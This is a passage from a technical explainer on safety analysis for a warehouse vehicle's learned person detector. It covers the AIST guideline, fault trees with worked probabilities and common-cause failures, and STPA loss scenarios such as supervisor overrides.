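In bright light most misses last for a single picture, and the program corrects 90% of them. If the developers test it only in these conditions and assume the same rate everywhere, they expect about 20 of the 195 misses to remain. In dim light, however, the detector often fails to find the worker at all, and the program corrects only 10%. The number that actually remains is

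95 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.90 = 99.5

This is about five times the expected number, although the program contains no error and works exactly as its authors specified.

To justify the reduction, the team needs to know whether one cause can make both the detector and the correction fail. It has to trace both back to their inputs and look for shared causes, such as dim light, a dirty lens or a failed camera. A fault tree is one way to do this, but the reduction removes the fault tree from the named requirements. A careful Lv 2 analysis could still find the shared causes, since it covers the whole system, but a team can meet the wording of Lv 2 without looking for them. It is safer to do the analysis first and claim the reduction only if the detector and the correction turn out to be independent.

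The first estimate of harm has a similar problem. The team needs it to choose the depth of the analysis, but a deeper analysis may show that the estimate was wrong. For example, the cart may hit a ladder that somebody is standing on. A fall can cause serious injury, and if nobody can intervene, the case belongs under IEC 61508. A team that began with "bruised ankle" and stopped at Lv 1 might never consider ladders. The team should therefore reconsider the AISL whenever the analysis finds a worse outcome. AIST's development model allows teams to return to earlier steps, as long as the final result is as consistent as if they had started again from there.

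### Reusing earlier analyses

A deeper analysis can start from existing material. AIST describes the search for risk factors as brainstorming without a right answer, and considers it hard to demonstrate with data that the result is thorough. A team can at least document where it looked. AIST takes three starting points from a NASA hazard analysis process: standard lists of hazards, records of earlier systems, and engineers' training and experience. It finds NASA's general list of 26 entries broad enough to be useful for other machines, especially those that move outdoors. AIST recommends that teams use all three starting points, add the exceptional cases they met while training trial models, and combine everything into one list of risk factors.

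Industries with a long record of safety analysis can reuse more existing work. Japan's guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety, whose second edition appeared in March 2021, link AI assessment to existing HAZOP studies and to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. Such studies already describe the dangerous deviations and their effects, so the team can concentrate on how an AI error might cause one of them or keep somebody from noticing it.

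The warehouse team can do the same with its HAZOP, which already lists "late braking" as a deviation that endangers people. The team adds the detector's errors as possible causes, such as finding a worker only at close range, and checks whether the listed safeguards still work when the detector is wrong. An old study can also mislead, because it may rely on a driver to see people in the aisle, and that safeguard is lost when the driver is removed.

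AIST allows a team reusing a trained detector to rely on the records of its earlier analysis if the earlier quality management met at least the new system's requirements and the new conditions of use are clearly a subset of the old ones. For example, a detector developed for both bright and dim warehouses could be reused in a bright one on this basis. AIST cautions that comparing the conditions can be difficult because analysts often leave part of the setting unstated. They may not have recorded, for instance, that all the workers in the first warehouse wore reflective vests.

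If the old records are missing and the quality requirements are low, a team may treat the detector's training data as unknown and concentrate on testing. It still has to do a new problem domain analysis and prepare new test data from the results. AIST doubts that spot checks of a trained model are enough without any analysis of its training data, and advises teams to learn as much about those data as they can.

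AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) provides assessment sheets, including one for system risks, and applies the guideline to five fictional systems. One of these, an automated guided vehicle, is close to the warehouse case, but the example covers only the business requirements and the required quality levels, and ends before the A-1 analysis. The self-driving car example is a more useful model for that step because it covers all the internal qualities.

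### Editions and successors

The fourth edition keeps the AISL tables, the one-level reduction and the three levels of A-1 from the third. Its main change to risk analysis is a new step before A-1, called A-0, in which the team examines the structure and causes of the problem. A-0 is one of several additions that raised the number of internal quality characteristics from nine to 14.

For safety, A-0 is a recommendation to identify risk factors with established methods, such as those in IEC 61508-1 or ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. AIST does not tie this recommendation to an AISL, so it still applies to the light cart after the reduction to AISL 0.2 and partly makes up for the missing fault tree. However, a team under time pressure can skip a recommendation more easily than a requirement.

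The fourth edition also discusses foundation models, which are large pretrained models that other developers adapt to their own purposes. A company that adapts one usually has no contract with the model's developer that divides the quality work between them, as it could if it had commissioned the model. AIST therefore makes the adapting company responsible for examining whatever quality information is available, comparing it with its own targets and making up any shortfall. The company is also responsible for testing and for managing quality in operation.

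AIST followed this edition with a guideline on generative AI in May 2025 and one on multimodal AI in March 2026. The 2023 edition mainly assumes supervised learning, in which developers train the model on examples labelled with the correct answers. The warehouse detector uses supervised learning, so the edition's tables and levels fit it well.

### Legal status

The guideline is voluntary and does not replace any law or official rule, but a customer can make its requirements binding by writing them into a development contract, which AIST lists among the intended uses. The contract should state who carries out the risk analysis. In AIST's example, the customer supplies a list of risks from similar products, and the developer analyses them with an established method. If the contract only sets an accuracy target on data that the customer provides, the customer remains responsible for whether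 those data suit the product's purpose.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life, considering both intended use and foreseeable misuse. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products. For these components, the requirement applies from 2 August 2028, under an amendment that entered into force in July 2026.

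## How does a fault tree trace an accident back to the weaknesses of a model?

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways one unwanted event can happen. Analysts write this "top event" at the top and list its immediate causes below it. They break down each cause in the same way until they reach basic events, which are simple enough to remedy or to estimate the likelihood of without dividing them further. For the warehouse vehicle, the top event is "the vehicle strikes a person", and one branch leads down to the conditions in which the detector fails to find people.

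Fault tree analysis comes from US aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set it out for nuclear regulators, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) updated it for NASA. NASA had avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986, because a calculation early in the Apollo programme had given a very low chance of taking astronauts to the moon and back.

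### Building the tree

Stamatelatos and colleagues divide fault tree analysis into eight steps. In the first five, the team states its objective, defines the top event, sets the scope, chooses the level of detail and agrees on ground rules, such as how to name events. It then builds the tree, evaluates it and interprets the results for the decision maker. Their handbook warns that a surprising number of analysts have defined the top event wrongly because they did not check it with the decision maker. A machine learning team might easily choose "the detector misses a person" as its top event, which leaves out the scanner and everything else that determines whether anyone gets hurt.

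Two kinds of gate connect the events. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the causes below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Analysts work downwards in small steps so that they don't skip a cause. If no water comes out of a tap, for example, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water reaches it, and a burst pipe in the street belongs several steps lower.

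For the vehicle, an encounter is an occasion on which it will strike somebody unless it brakes. This is narrower than the meetings with people in the SIL calculation, because most people are out of the vehicle's way or step aside. A simple tree for one encounter looks like this:

- The vehicle strikes a person (OR gate)
  - B: the brakes fail
  - Nothing makes the vehicle brake in time (AND gate)
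    - D: the detector misses the person
    - The scanner does not keep the vehicle stopped (OR gate)
      - S: the scanner fails to trigger a stop
      - O: the supervisor overrides the stop

With + for OR and · for AND, the top event is

B + D·(S + O) = B + D·S + D·O

The three terms on the right are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. Brake failure is enough by itself. A missed person leads to a collision only if the scanner also fails or the supervisor overrides its stop.

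To calculate the probability of the top event, analysts multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add up the results:

P(top event) ≈ Σ P(Mᵢ), where P(Mᵢ) = P(E₁) × P(E₂) × … × P(Eₖ)

Here Mᵢ is a minimal cut set and E₁ to Eₖ are its basic events. The sum counts an accident twice if two cut sets occur together, but Stamatelatos and colleagues put this error at about 10% at most when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of the basic events can cause much larger errors, because it is correct only if the events in a cut set are independent.

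### Replacing the single event "detector misses person"

An existing tree may give event D a single probability from a test set, but that figure is hard to relate to accidents. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found this gap in an earlier template for safety cases. One of its sample claims limited crashes to 89 per million miles, and another stated that an object detector identified traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template did not show how the detection rate affected the crash rate.

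The NASA handbook recommends developing a tree down to the level with the best data, and further if analysts cannot show that an event is independent of the others. Both reasons apply to the detector, because its developers can measure misses separately for dim and bright aisles, and whatever hides a person from the camera may also affect the scanner.

To extend the tree, the analysts leave the other branches as they are and turn D into an OR gate. Below it they place one event for each triggering condition, with the probability P(condition) × P(miss given condition). The handbook has a symbol for this, a form of the INHIBIT gate, which combines a condition with the share of cases in which the condition leads to the output. The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover all encounters, so the analysts also need an entry for ordinary conditions. The overall miss rate is then

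P(miss) = Σ P(Cᵢ) × P(miss | Cᵢ)

Salay and colleagues use the same split for automated driving. They first divide the crash rate among dangerous scenarios and the patterns of perception errors that would cause a crash in each, then divide the rate of each pattern among the environmental conditions that affect perception. By default, they assume that all other parts of the vehicle work as designed, so a team whose scanner can fail has to add those failures.

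### The vehicle in numbers

Suppose the vehicle has 0.5 encounters an hour. In 98% of them, conditions are ordinary and the detector misses 0.1% of people. In the other 2%, the aisle is dim, a load partly hides the person, and the detector misses 5% of people. These figures, like all the vehicle's numbers, are illustrative.

- Ordinary conditions: 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098
- Dim aisle, person partly hidden: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00100

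The detector misses 0.198% of people on average, and about half of these misses occur in a condition that makes up only one encounter in 50.

Suppose also that the scanner fails to stop the vehicle in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, whether or not the detector has missed the person. Leaving out the brakes and the supervisor, the collision rate is

0.5 × 0.00198 × 0.001 = 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

or about one collision in a million hours.

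The figure of 1 in 1,000 is the assumed probability that the scanner fails to stop the vehicle in a given encounter. It includes cases where the scanner is working but cannot sense a person because they are outside the plane it sweeps. A SIL certificate does not supply this probability, because the SIL 2 band for the protective stop is a range of dangerous failures per hour. The collision rate is close to the upper limit of SIL 2 only by coincidence, since the two figures count different events.

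The detector's misses also determine how often the vehicle needs the scanner. A rate of 0.5 × 0.00198 misses an hour gives about 8.7 demands on the scanner in a year of continuous running. Suppose an update reduces false alarms but raises the miss rate in the dim, partly hidden condition from 5% to 20%. Demands then rise to about 22 a year, and the collision rate rises to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour with the same scanner. The SIL assessment used the demand rate as an input, so a worse detector can invalidate that assessment.

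### When the same load blinds both sensors

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several components fail together. Stamatelatos and colleagues show its effect with three redundant components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times as high.

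In the warehouse, the load that hides a person from the camera may also block the scanner's beam. Suppose this happens in 10% of the misses that occur when the light is dim and the person is partly hidden. The scanner's other failures remain at 1 in 1,000.

| Combination of events | Collisions per hour, independent failures only | Collisions per hour, load can block the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Miss in ordinary conditions, and the scanner fails independently | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
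| Miss in the dim, partly hidden condition, and the scanner fails independently | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Miss in the dim, partly hidden condition, and the load blocks the scanner | 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The collision rate is about 51 times as high as before. One vehicle running continuously would have a collision about every two years on average, instead of less than once a century. The detector's miss rate and the scanner's rate of independent failures have not changed.

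A team could easily overlook this event, because the handbook's rule of thumb is to include common-cause failures wherever a system has identical active components in parallel, and a camera and a laser scanner are not identical. But the handbook also lists a shared harsh environment as a common cause and advises analysts to model a common-cause failure when in doubt. For a learned detector and its backup, following that advice is safer than relying on the rule of thumb.

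The fault tree for driverless freight trains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) has a branch for such failures. Its top event is that the system reports no obstacle when there is one. One part of the tree covers disagreements between two channels that the voter, the unit comparing them, fails to handle. Another covers simultaneous faults in both channels, either in the sensors or in the perceptors that interpret the sensor data. The analysis includes a separate step to demonstrate that the two perceptors are statistically independent. The warehouse team needs a similar step, in which it tests the scanner in the situations where the detector fails.

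### Ranking the causes

Importance measures rank events by their effect on the top event. One of them, risk reduction worth, is the top event's current probability or rate divided by its value if a given cause never occurred. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability.

Two possible updates to the detector show why the ranking is useful. The first removes every miss in ordinary conditions, and the second removes every miss in the dim, partly hidden condition. Either would reduce the average miss rate from about 0.2% to about 0.1%, so they would score about the same on a test set with the same mix of encounters. But when the load can block the scanner, the first reduces collisions by about 1% and the second by a factor of about 104.

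The ranking can be wrong if the analysts treat related conditions as independent. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, used illustrative data to model a two-sensor perception system with both a fault tree and a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes with probabilities attached. The fault tree treated object size, object distance, traffic density and occlusion (something blocking the view) as independent, while the network made occlusion depend on traffic density and object size. They ranked the four conditions by Birnbaum importance, which measures how strongly the top event's probability responds to a change in one event's probability. Occlusion ranked third in the fault tree and first in the network.

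Heavy occlusion combined with dense traffic had the largest effect of any pair of conditions in the network. It raised the rate of missed objects to about 32 times the rate with no occlusion and light traffic. Each condition mainly impaired a different sensor, so together they defeated the redundancy.

The warehouse analysts can avoid part of this problem by directly estimating the share of encounters in which both conditions occur together. Suppose 10% of encounters take place in dim aisles, and a load partly hides the person in 5% of all encounters. Multiplying the two gives 0.5%, but the true share could be the 2% used above if the tall loads stand mostly in the dim aisles.

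A high rank also doesn't show which remedy will work. In another illustrative model by Gansch and colleagues, a detector missed fewer objects in bright scenes, largely because those scenes had better weather. An engineer who relied on this correlation would brighten all the pictures, but doing so raised the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting them towards medium brightness instead, which the causal analysis favoured, lowered it to 5.39%. Likewise, new lamps in the dim aisles would help little if the loads cause most of the misses there.

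### Are model errors the right kind of event for a fault tree?

A trained model that no longer learns is deterministic, so its errors recur with the same input, as systematic faults do. The multiplication above instead treats a detector's miss as random. Aviation practice uses probabilities in fault trees only for random hardware failures. It leaves errors in conventional software out of the tree and controls them through the development process.

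Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, departs from this practice in an analysis of an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera on the taxiing aircraft supplies images to a neural network that detects "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. The top event is a malfunction of this warning, and insufficient performance of the learned component is one of the basic events. Pai justifies the probability by locating the randomness in the inputs:

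P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over the inputs x for which the model's output is wrong

The model's response to each input is fixed, but inputs arrive with certain frequencies, so errors have a long-run frequency too. This answers the objection in principle. The probability therefore describes the model in a particular environment rather than the model alone.

A harder objection is that errors cluster. Pai's safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, independently each time, the probability of seven or more misses is

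Σ C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ for k = 7 to 12, or about 0.00005

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. This is a quarter of the allowance, so a network that fails on one image in ten appears to be good enough.

But the 12 images show the same sign from nearly the same position and in the same light. In the extreme case, the network detects a sign in all 12 images or in none. Missing 10% of images would then mean missing 10% of signs, which is 500 times the allowance. Pai accepts that successive images are not independent. The formula only sets the requirements, and developers must verify the component with realistic, dependent image sequences.

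Pai also argues that the requirements are the minimum needed, because random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. Even so, a team has to test both the limit per image and the limit for whole sequences, since a network with clustered misses can meet the first and fail the second. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) makes a similar assumption, treating detection results on different samples over time as independent. Its fault tree combines a component's missed detections with the failures of a monitor that should override the component.

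A fault tree can account for clusters by using a dangerous sequence of errors as its basic event instead of a single wrong image. Salay and colleagues define such sequences, for example an object detector missing something within 20 metres in at least 30% of the moments of a drive. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) traces how missed objects lead to errors in the tracker, which follows objects over time, and then to hazardous braking by the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's behaviour. A further tree has separate branches for tracking errors, underestimated speeds and both together.

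The warehouse calculation also counts whole encounters, and a miss means the detector did not find the person in time. Clustering does not change the calculated average number of misses per hour, but it matters when engineers expect one output to correct another.

Error rates also depend on the site. The National Academies explain that statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by accepting more errors in rare cases, so errors increase where those cases are common. Conditional rates partly solve this, because analysts can recalculate the tree for a new site using that site's mix of conditions. However, the rates apply there only if each condition means the same thing at both sites. A "dim" aisle in a second warehouse may be darker than anything in the tests, which would make its miss rate unknown.

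### How far to trust the numbers

Analysts can use intervals instead of single figures. Suppose the 10% for the blocked scanner comes from 20 independent staged trials in which the detector missed a partly hidden person, and the load blocked the scanner in two of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for the 10% is 1.2% to 31.7%. With the other figures unchanged, the collision rate could be from 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

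The upper figure is more than 20 times the lower one, so the team should not report 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ as the vehicle's collision rate. But even the lower figure is seven times the rate for independent failures, and the blocked scanner accounts for 86% of it, so the team knows to tackle the blocked scanner first. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a similar pattern in conventional systems: events often differ in importance by orders of magnitude, and their ranking holds even when the data are imprecise.

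Narrower intervals need much more data. Pai calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent samples to keep the gap between the measured and true error rates within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger gap. This number comes from a deliberately pessimistic formula, and Pai notes that other methods can reduce it if their assumptions hold. The interval covers only sampling error, so the true share may lie outside it if the staged trials use lower loads than the warehouse does.

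Some teams may prefer to use the tree without numbers. The NASA handbook describes a fault tree as a qualitative model that analysts can choose to quantify, and the drawing alone can show that "a load stands in front of the person" belongs under both the detector and the scanner. Ranking the cut sets without probabilities is less reliable. Analysts usually sort them by the number of events, so brake failure comes first because it needs no second event. But a missed detection (5%) combined with a blocked scanner (10%) may be far more likely than brake failure. The handbook warns that combinations of frequent, almost harmless events are often more dangerous than a rare single failure.

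The supervisor's override is hard to include in either a qualitative or a quantitative fault tree. It is an error of commission, meaning a wrong action rather than the omission of a necessary one. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts generally leave such errors out of fault trees because the possible wrong actions are hard to delimit and their probabilities are hard to assess. The probability of an override also depends on the number of false alarms, so it may change whenever the developers retrain the detector. Stamatelatos and colleagues also tell analysts to cut feedback loops when they draw a tree, so a fault tree is poorly suited to showing how the detector, the supervisor and the developers influence one another over time.

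## How does STPA find risks that arise without any component failing?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) keeps the feedback loops that analysts cut when they draw a fault tree. It is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of accidents that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed in the early 2000s. In STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control, which means that nothing in the system enforces a limit that safety requires, such as a minimum distance between a moving vehicle and a person. The cause can be a broken part, but it can also be a missing instruction, a misleading measurement, or two sound parts that work badly together.

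Thomas (2018) illustrates this with an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Pilots must not reverse the engines' thrust in the air, so the software unlocked the reversers only after it had detected a landing. Its conditions included a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. A crosswind brought one side of the aircraft down first, and the wheels slid over the wet runway. The reversers stayed locked for nine seconds, until the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 suffered serious injuries, although the software had worked as designed. Airbus later lowered the weight condition to 2 tons. A fault tree could have included this event only if an analyst had already recognised that software working as designed could prevent the aircraft from braking when it needed to.

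In STAMP, a controller is any program, person or organisation that issues commands. These commands are called control actions, and the information the controller gets back is called feedback. The controller uses feedback to update its process model, which is its representation of the current situation, and its control algorithm uses that model to select the next command. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, calls the contents of the process model "beliefs", which in software are only stored values, such as "lane empty".

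The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how these parts interact. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how sensors on the landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it. The computer registered a touchdown in its process model and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, which would have been the correct command if the lander had landed.

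Leveson and Thomas argue that older methods, which study components separately and combine the results, work only if each component behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system and no feedback loops connect the components. The warehouse supervisor does not meet these conditions, because the supervisor's overrides depend on earlier false alarms.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

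In STPA, analysts define losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out why those actions could occur. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) applies all four steps to a driverless machine that carries goods around an industrial site under a human supervisor, so the example is a close model for the warehouse vehicle.

A loss is anything that the stakeholders refuse to accept. In the warehouse, the losses are death or injury (L-1), damage to the load or vehicle (L-2) and late deliveries (L-3). The analysts then link each hazard to its losses. The first two hazards come from the SIL assessment:

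- H-1: The vehicle drives towards a person with too little room to stop (L-1).
- H-2: The load slides off the vehicle (L-1, L-2).
- H-3: The vehicle stands still although its lane is clear (L-3).

Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to describe a state of the whole system, without naming a component. "Brake failure" and "the detector misses a person" are causes, and an analyst who lists them as hazards has already narrowed the search. The list should have no more than about seven to ten hazards. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the vehicle must always have enough room to stop before it reaches a person.

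Berger recommends also listing the operating conditions at this stage, such as crossings, slopes, shadows and fog, so that analysts can later combine them with each command. A team that has done AIST's problem domain analysis can reuse the attributes from that analysis. Berger also describes STPA as a worst-case method, in which analysts do not rely on existing safeguards. The warehouse team therefore cannot dismiss a scenario just because the scanner should catch it.

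In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, with the controllers that have the most authority at the top, commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. For the warehouse, it contains these controllers:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | What its process model must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Approves new models, sets speed limits and staffing | Test reports, delivery figures, accident reports | Whether the vehicle is safe enough to run |
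| Retraining team | Selects data, sets labelling rules, trains new models | Test scores, logs from the warehouse | Where the detector goes wrong |
| Maintenance team | Cleans, adjusts and replaces sensors | Fault reports, inspections | Whether the sensors still work as they did when new |
| Supervisor | Clears or overrides a stop | Alarm messages, camera pictures | Whether the stop has a good reason |
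| Vehicle controller | Sets the speed, stops and restarts the vehicle | People's positions from the detector, speed | Whether the lane ahead is empty |
| Scanner's safety logic | Triggers the protective stop | Distances in one plane | Whether something is too close |

The detector appears only as a source of feedback, because it issues no commands. The drawing reveals missing connections even before anyone looks for unsafe commands. For example, if the maintenance team fits a different camera, this structure has no channel for telling the retraining team, whose training pictures came from the old one.

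### Four ways a stop command can be unsafe

In the third step, the analysts take each control action and ask when it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action. For the command "stop" from the vehicle controller, each has a concrete form:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not command a stop when a worker crouches in the lane ahead. | H-1 |
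| Provided | The controller commands a full stop while the vehicle is turning with a tall, loose load. | H-2 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller commands a stop only after the worker is closer than the braking distance. | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller releases the stop when the worker bends down but is still in the lane. | H-1 |

Each command is unsafe because of its context. A full stop protects people on a straight lane but endangers anyone standing beside the vehicle in a bend. The detector's accuracy score is relevant to the first row, but the unsafe command in the second row can occur even when the detector is right.

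In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe control action could occur and why a correct command might have no effect. Berger considers the handbook vague on this step and gives practitioners questions for each part of the control loop, such as how a controller's model of the situation could become wrong. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, because new practitioners can get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

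A stop can end too soon if a worker in the lane bends down to pick up a label and the detector no longer reports anybody. After half a second without a detection, the controller deletes the worker from its process model and restarts the vehicle. The detector may still be within its permitted miss rate, and the controller follows its specification. The flaw is the rule that treats a missing detection as evidence that the lane is empty. The analysts therefore derive the constraint that, once the vehicle has stopped for a person, the controller must not restart it until it has positive evidence that the person has left. More training pictures of people bending down would make the scenario rarer, but the constraint also covers postures that are missing from the training pictures.

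A correct command can also fail. The controller commands a stop in time, but the vehicle slides on the wet floor. The constraint is that the speed limit must depend on the state of the floor and the weight of the load. Berger gives a similar example, in which designers consider 30 km/h safe but bad weather lengthens the braking distance.

### When the learned component gives feedback, and when it is the controller

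The warehouse detector can cause harm only through the process models of the vehicle controller and the supervisor. The controller uses the detector's outputs to locate people, and those outputs also determine which alarms the supervisor sees. Analysts can therefore reduce the risk by requiring better feedback or by restricting what a controller may infer from poor feedback. For example, the controller could treat a dim aisle as possibly occupied whatever the detector reports, and drive the vehicle through it at walking pace.

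That second option is not available if a learned model issues the commands itself. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The resulting policy can turn sensor readings directly into steering and braking. Engineers cannot find a stored value for "lane empty" in such a policy, or a rule that uses it, so they cannot tell a false belief from a bad rule.

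In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to this case. They leave the first step unchanged. They divide the policy's mission into phases instead of modelling the policy's internal control structure, and test the trained policy on each phase separately. They then add sensor noise, delays or wind to the tests to find which conditions produce unsafe actions, and use the findings to change the rewards and the training programme.

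Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest, with a required distance of at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The results for flying around a single tree were:

| Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, 90% of flights succeeded. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to evasive commands of the wrong strength. In the easiest test, with one tree and no wind, every flight succeeded, but the drone came closer to the tree than the constraint allowed. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have missed this, because the drone reached its target.

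Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training. Their data support this only weakly. One of the 20 flights at that wind speed failed, and the drone broke the distance rule in still air. Twenty flights is also a small sample, since a drone that fails one flight in ten would complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time. The researchers then planned further training at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close, but they do not report the results. They acknowledge that their tests find correlations between conditions and failures but do not explain the policy's decisions, and that real flights may expose problems absent from the simulation.

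The adaptation leaves out supervisors, maintenance staff and managers because it searches for loss scenarios by experiment rather than by analysing the control structure. A warehouse with a learned driving policy would therefore need the experiments for the policy and ordinary STPA for the people around it.

### Labelling, training data, retraining and release

The people who build a model issue control actions as well. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, included them in three case studies chosen for their different kinds of model:

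- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies
- a reinforcement learning system, under development in Canada, that doses insulin for people with diabetes without a human in the loop
- text-to-image models, built on transformers or related designs, that artists use to sketch storyboards for videos.

They drew three control diagrams for each case, which together covered data collection, model development and use. They found that the concepts and steps of STPA applied with few changes. The unsafe control actions fell into three groups. The most common were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. The other two groups were poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication between teams.

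The choice of input variables shows why the search should start with the data. The sepsis model is supposed to raise an alarm before doctors suspect an infection, but the team that processes the data could select variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. The model would then probably do well on past records and give little early warning on the ward. No part of the software would be faulty, and a test on the same kind of records would not reveal the mistake.

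Rismani and colleagues found missing feedback between teams across the cases. Model developers often use datasets that another group collected earlier, and they have no channel for telling that group about problems in the data. The rules for using a model can also change the direction of control. If a hospital requires doctors to act on the sepsis alarm, the model constrains the doctor, although the designers may have intended the doctor to constrain the model.

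These findings show that the method can describe AI development, but not that it makes AI safer. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked them against the literature and with experts. The study did not measure whether the teams changed anything as a result, or whether another method would have found the same problems. Rismani and colleagues also point out that the language of commands and feedback does not describe some human relations well, such as decisions people make together.

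In the warehouse, the same approach gives scenarios for each stage of the detector's development:

| Stage | Unsafe control action | Why it could happen | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Labellers leave out people who are mostly hidden. | The instructions come from a project that counted visitors. | Labellers must mark everyone of whom any part is visible. |
| Training data | The team collects pictures from the day shift only. | The vehicles upload pictures only in the afternoon. | The data must cover every shift in which the vehicle runs. |
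| Retraining | The team removes false alarms and does not notice new misses. | False alarms produce complaints, while most misses leave no record. | The team must receive a record of each person whom the scanner found and the detector missed. |
| Release | The manager approves a model that does worse in dim aisles. | The test report contains only an average. | The manager must have results for each condition before approving a model. |

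The retraining scenario is likely to recur in other systems with a learned detector. Every false alarm halts the vehicle, so somebody notices and complains. When the detector misses a person, the scanner usually stops the vehicle or the person steps aside, so the miss usually goes unreported. A team that judges its model by complaints will therefore keep making the detector less sensitive, and each update will look like an improvement because complaints fall.

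For release decisions, analysts can compare the constraints from STPA with the conditions under which a model may go into use. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) does this for the most capable general-purpose models. It treats evaluation results as an input to the process models, and safety constraints as a check on the developer's conditions for safe deployment. If the warehouse analysis requires walking pace in dim aisles and the release document does not mention speed, the comparison shows that this constraint is missing from the document.

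### How correct stops can end in a collision

STPA treats the supervisor's override as a control action. The override is unsafe if the supervisor provides it while a person is in front of the vehicle. The analysts then have to explain why a competent supervisor would do that.

In an illustrative example, the vehicle stops for a person 12 times a day, matching the fault tree's 0.5 encounters an hour, and the supervisor has to clear every stop. The detector's specification allows one false alarm for every 100 person-like objects the vehicle passes. In autumn the vehicle passes 1,200 of these objects a day and stops for 12 of them, so half of all stops are genuine. In winter, staff hang their jackets along the racks. The vehicle now passes 10,800 person-like objects a day and stops for 108, so only one stop in ten is genuine. The false alarm rate per object is still 1%, so the detector still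 meets its specification.

If the supervisor's desk handles ten such vehicles, the supervisor has to clear a stop every six minutes in autumn and every 72 seconds in winter.

If loose film has stopped the vehicle, the scanner would stop it again as soon as it restarted. An override therefore suspends both the detector's stop and the scanner's stop for the next five metres.

To understand a human controller, Berger recommends France's extension of STPA, in which the analyst asks how the person chooses an action, what the person believes, and where those beliefs came from. In this case, the supervisor wants to keep goods moving and can either override the stop or send somebody to look, which takes ten minutes. The camera picture shows a dim aisle with jackets in it. The alarm message is the same whichever sensor caused the stop, and the supervisor thinks that the scanner still protects people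 after an override. Experience supports the habit of overriding, because nine stops in ten have been false. The few times somebody was there, that person stepped aside and nobody reported it.

One evening a worker kneels beside a rack to repair a shelf. The detector finds the worker and the vehicle stops. The supervisor sees another stop among the jackets and overrides it. The vehicle moves off with the scanner's stop suspended and hits the worker.

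The detector reported the person, and the brakes worked. The override had suspended the scanner, which would otherwise have stopped the vehicle. A new supervisor would face the same alarms, dim picture and ten-minute wait, though an investigator could call the event human error.

The scenario also corrects the fault tree. There, an override leads to a collision only if the detector has missed the person, which is the cut set D·O. But this override cancels the detector's stop as well, so it is enough by itself, and the expression for the top event becomes

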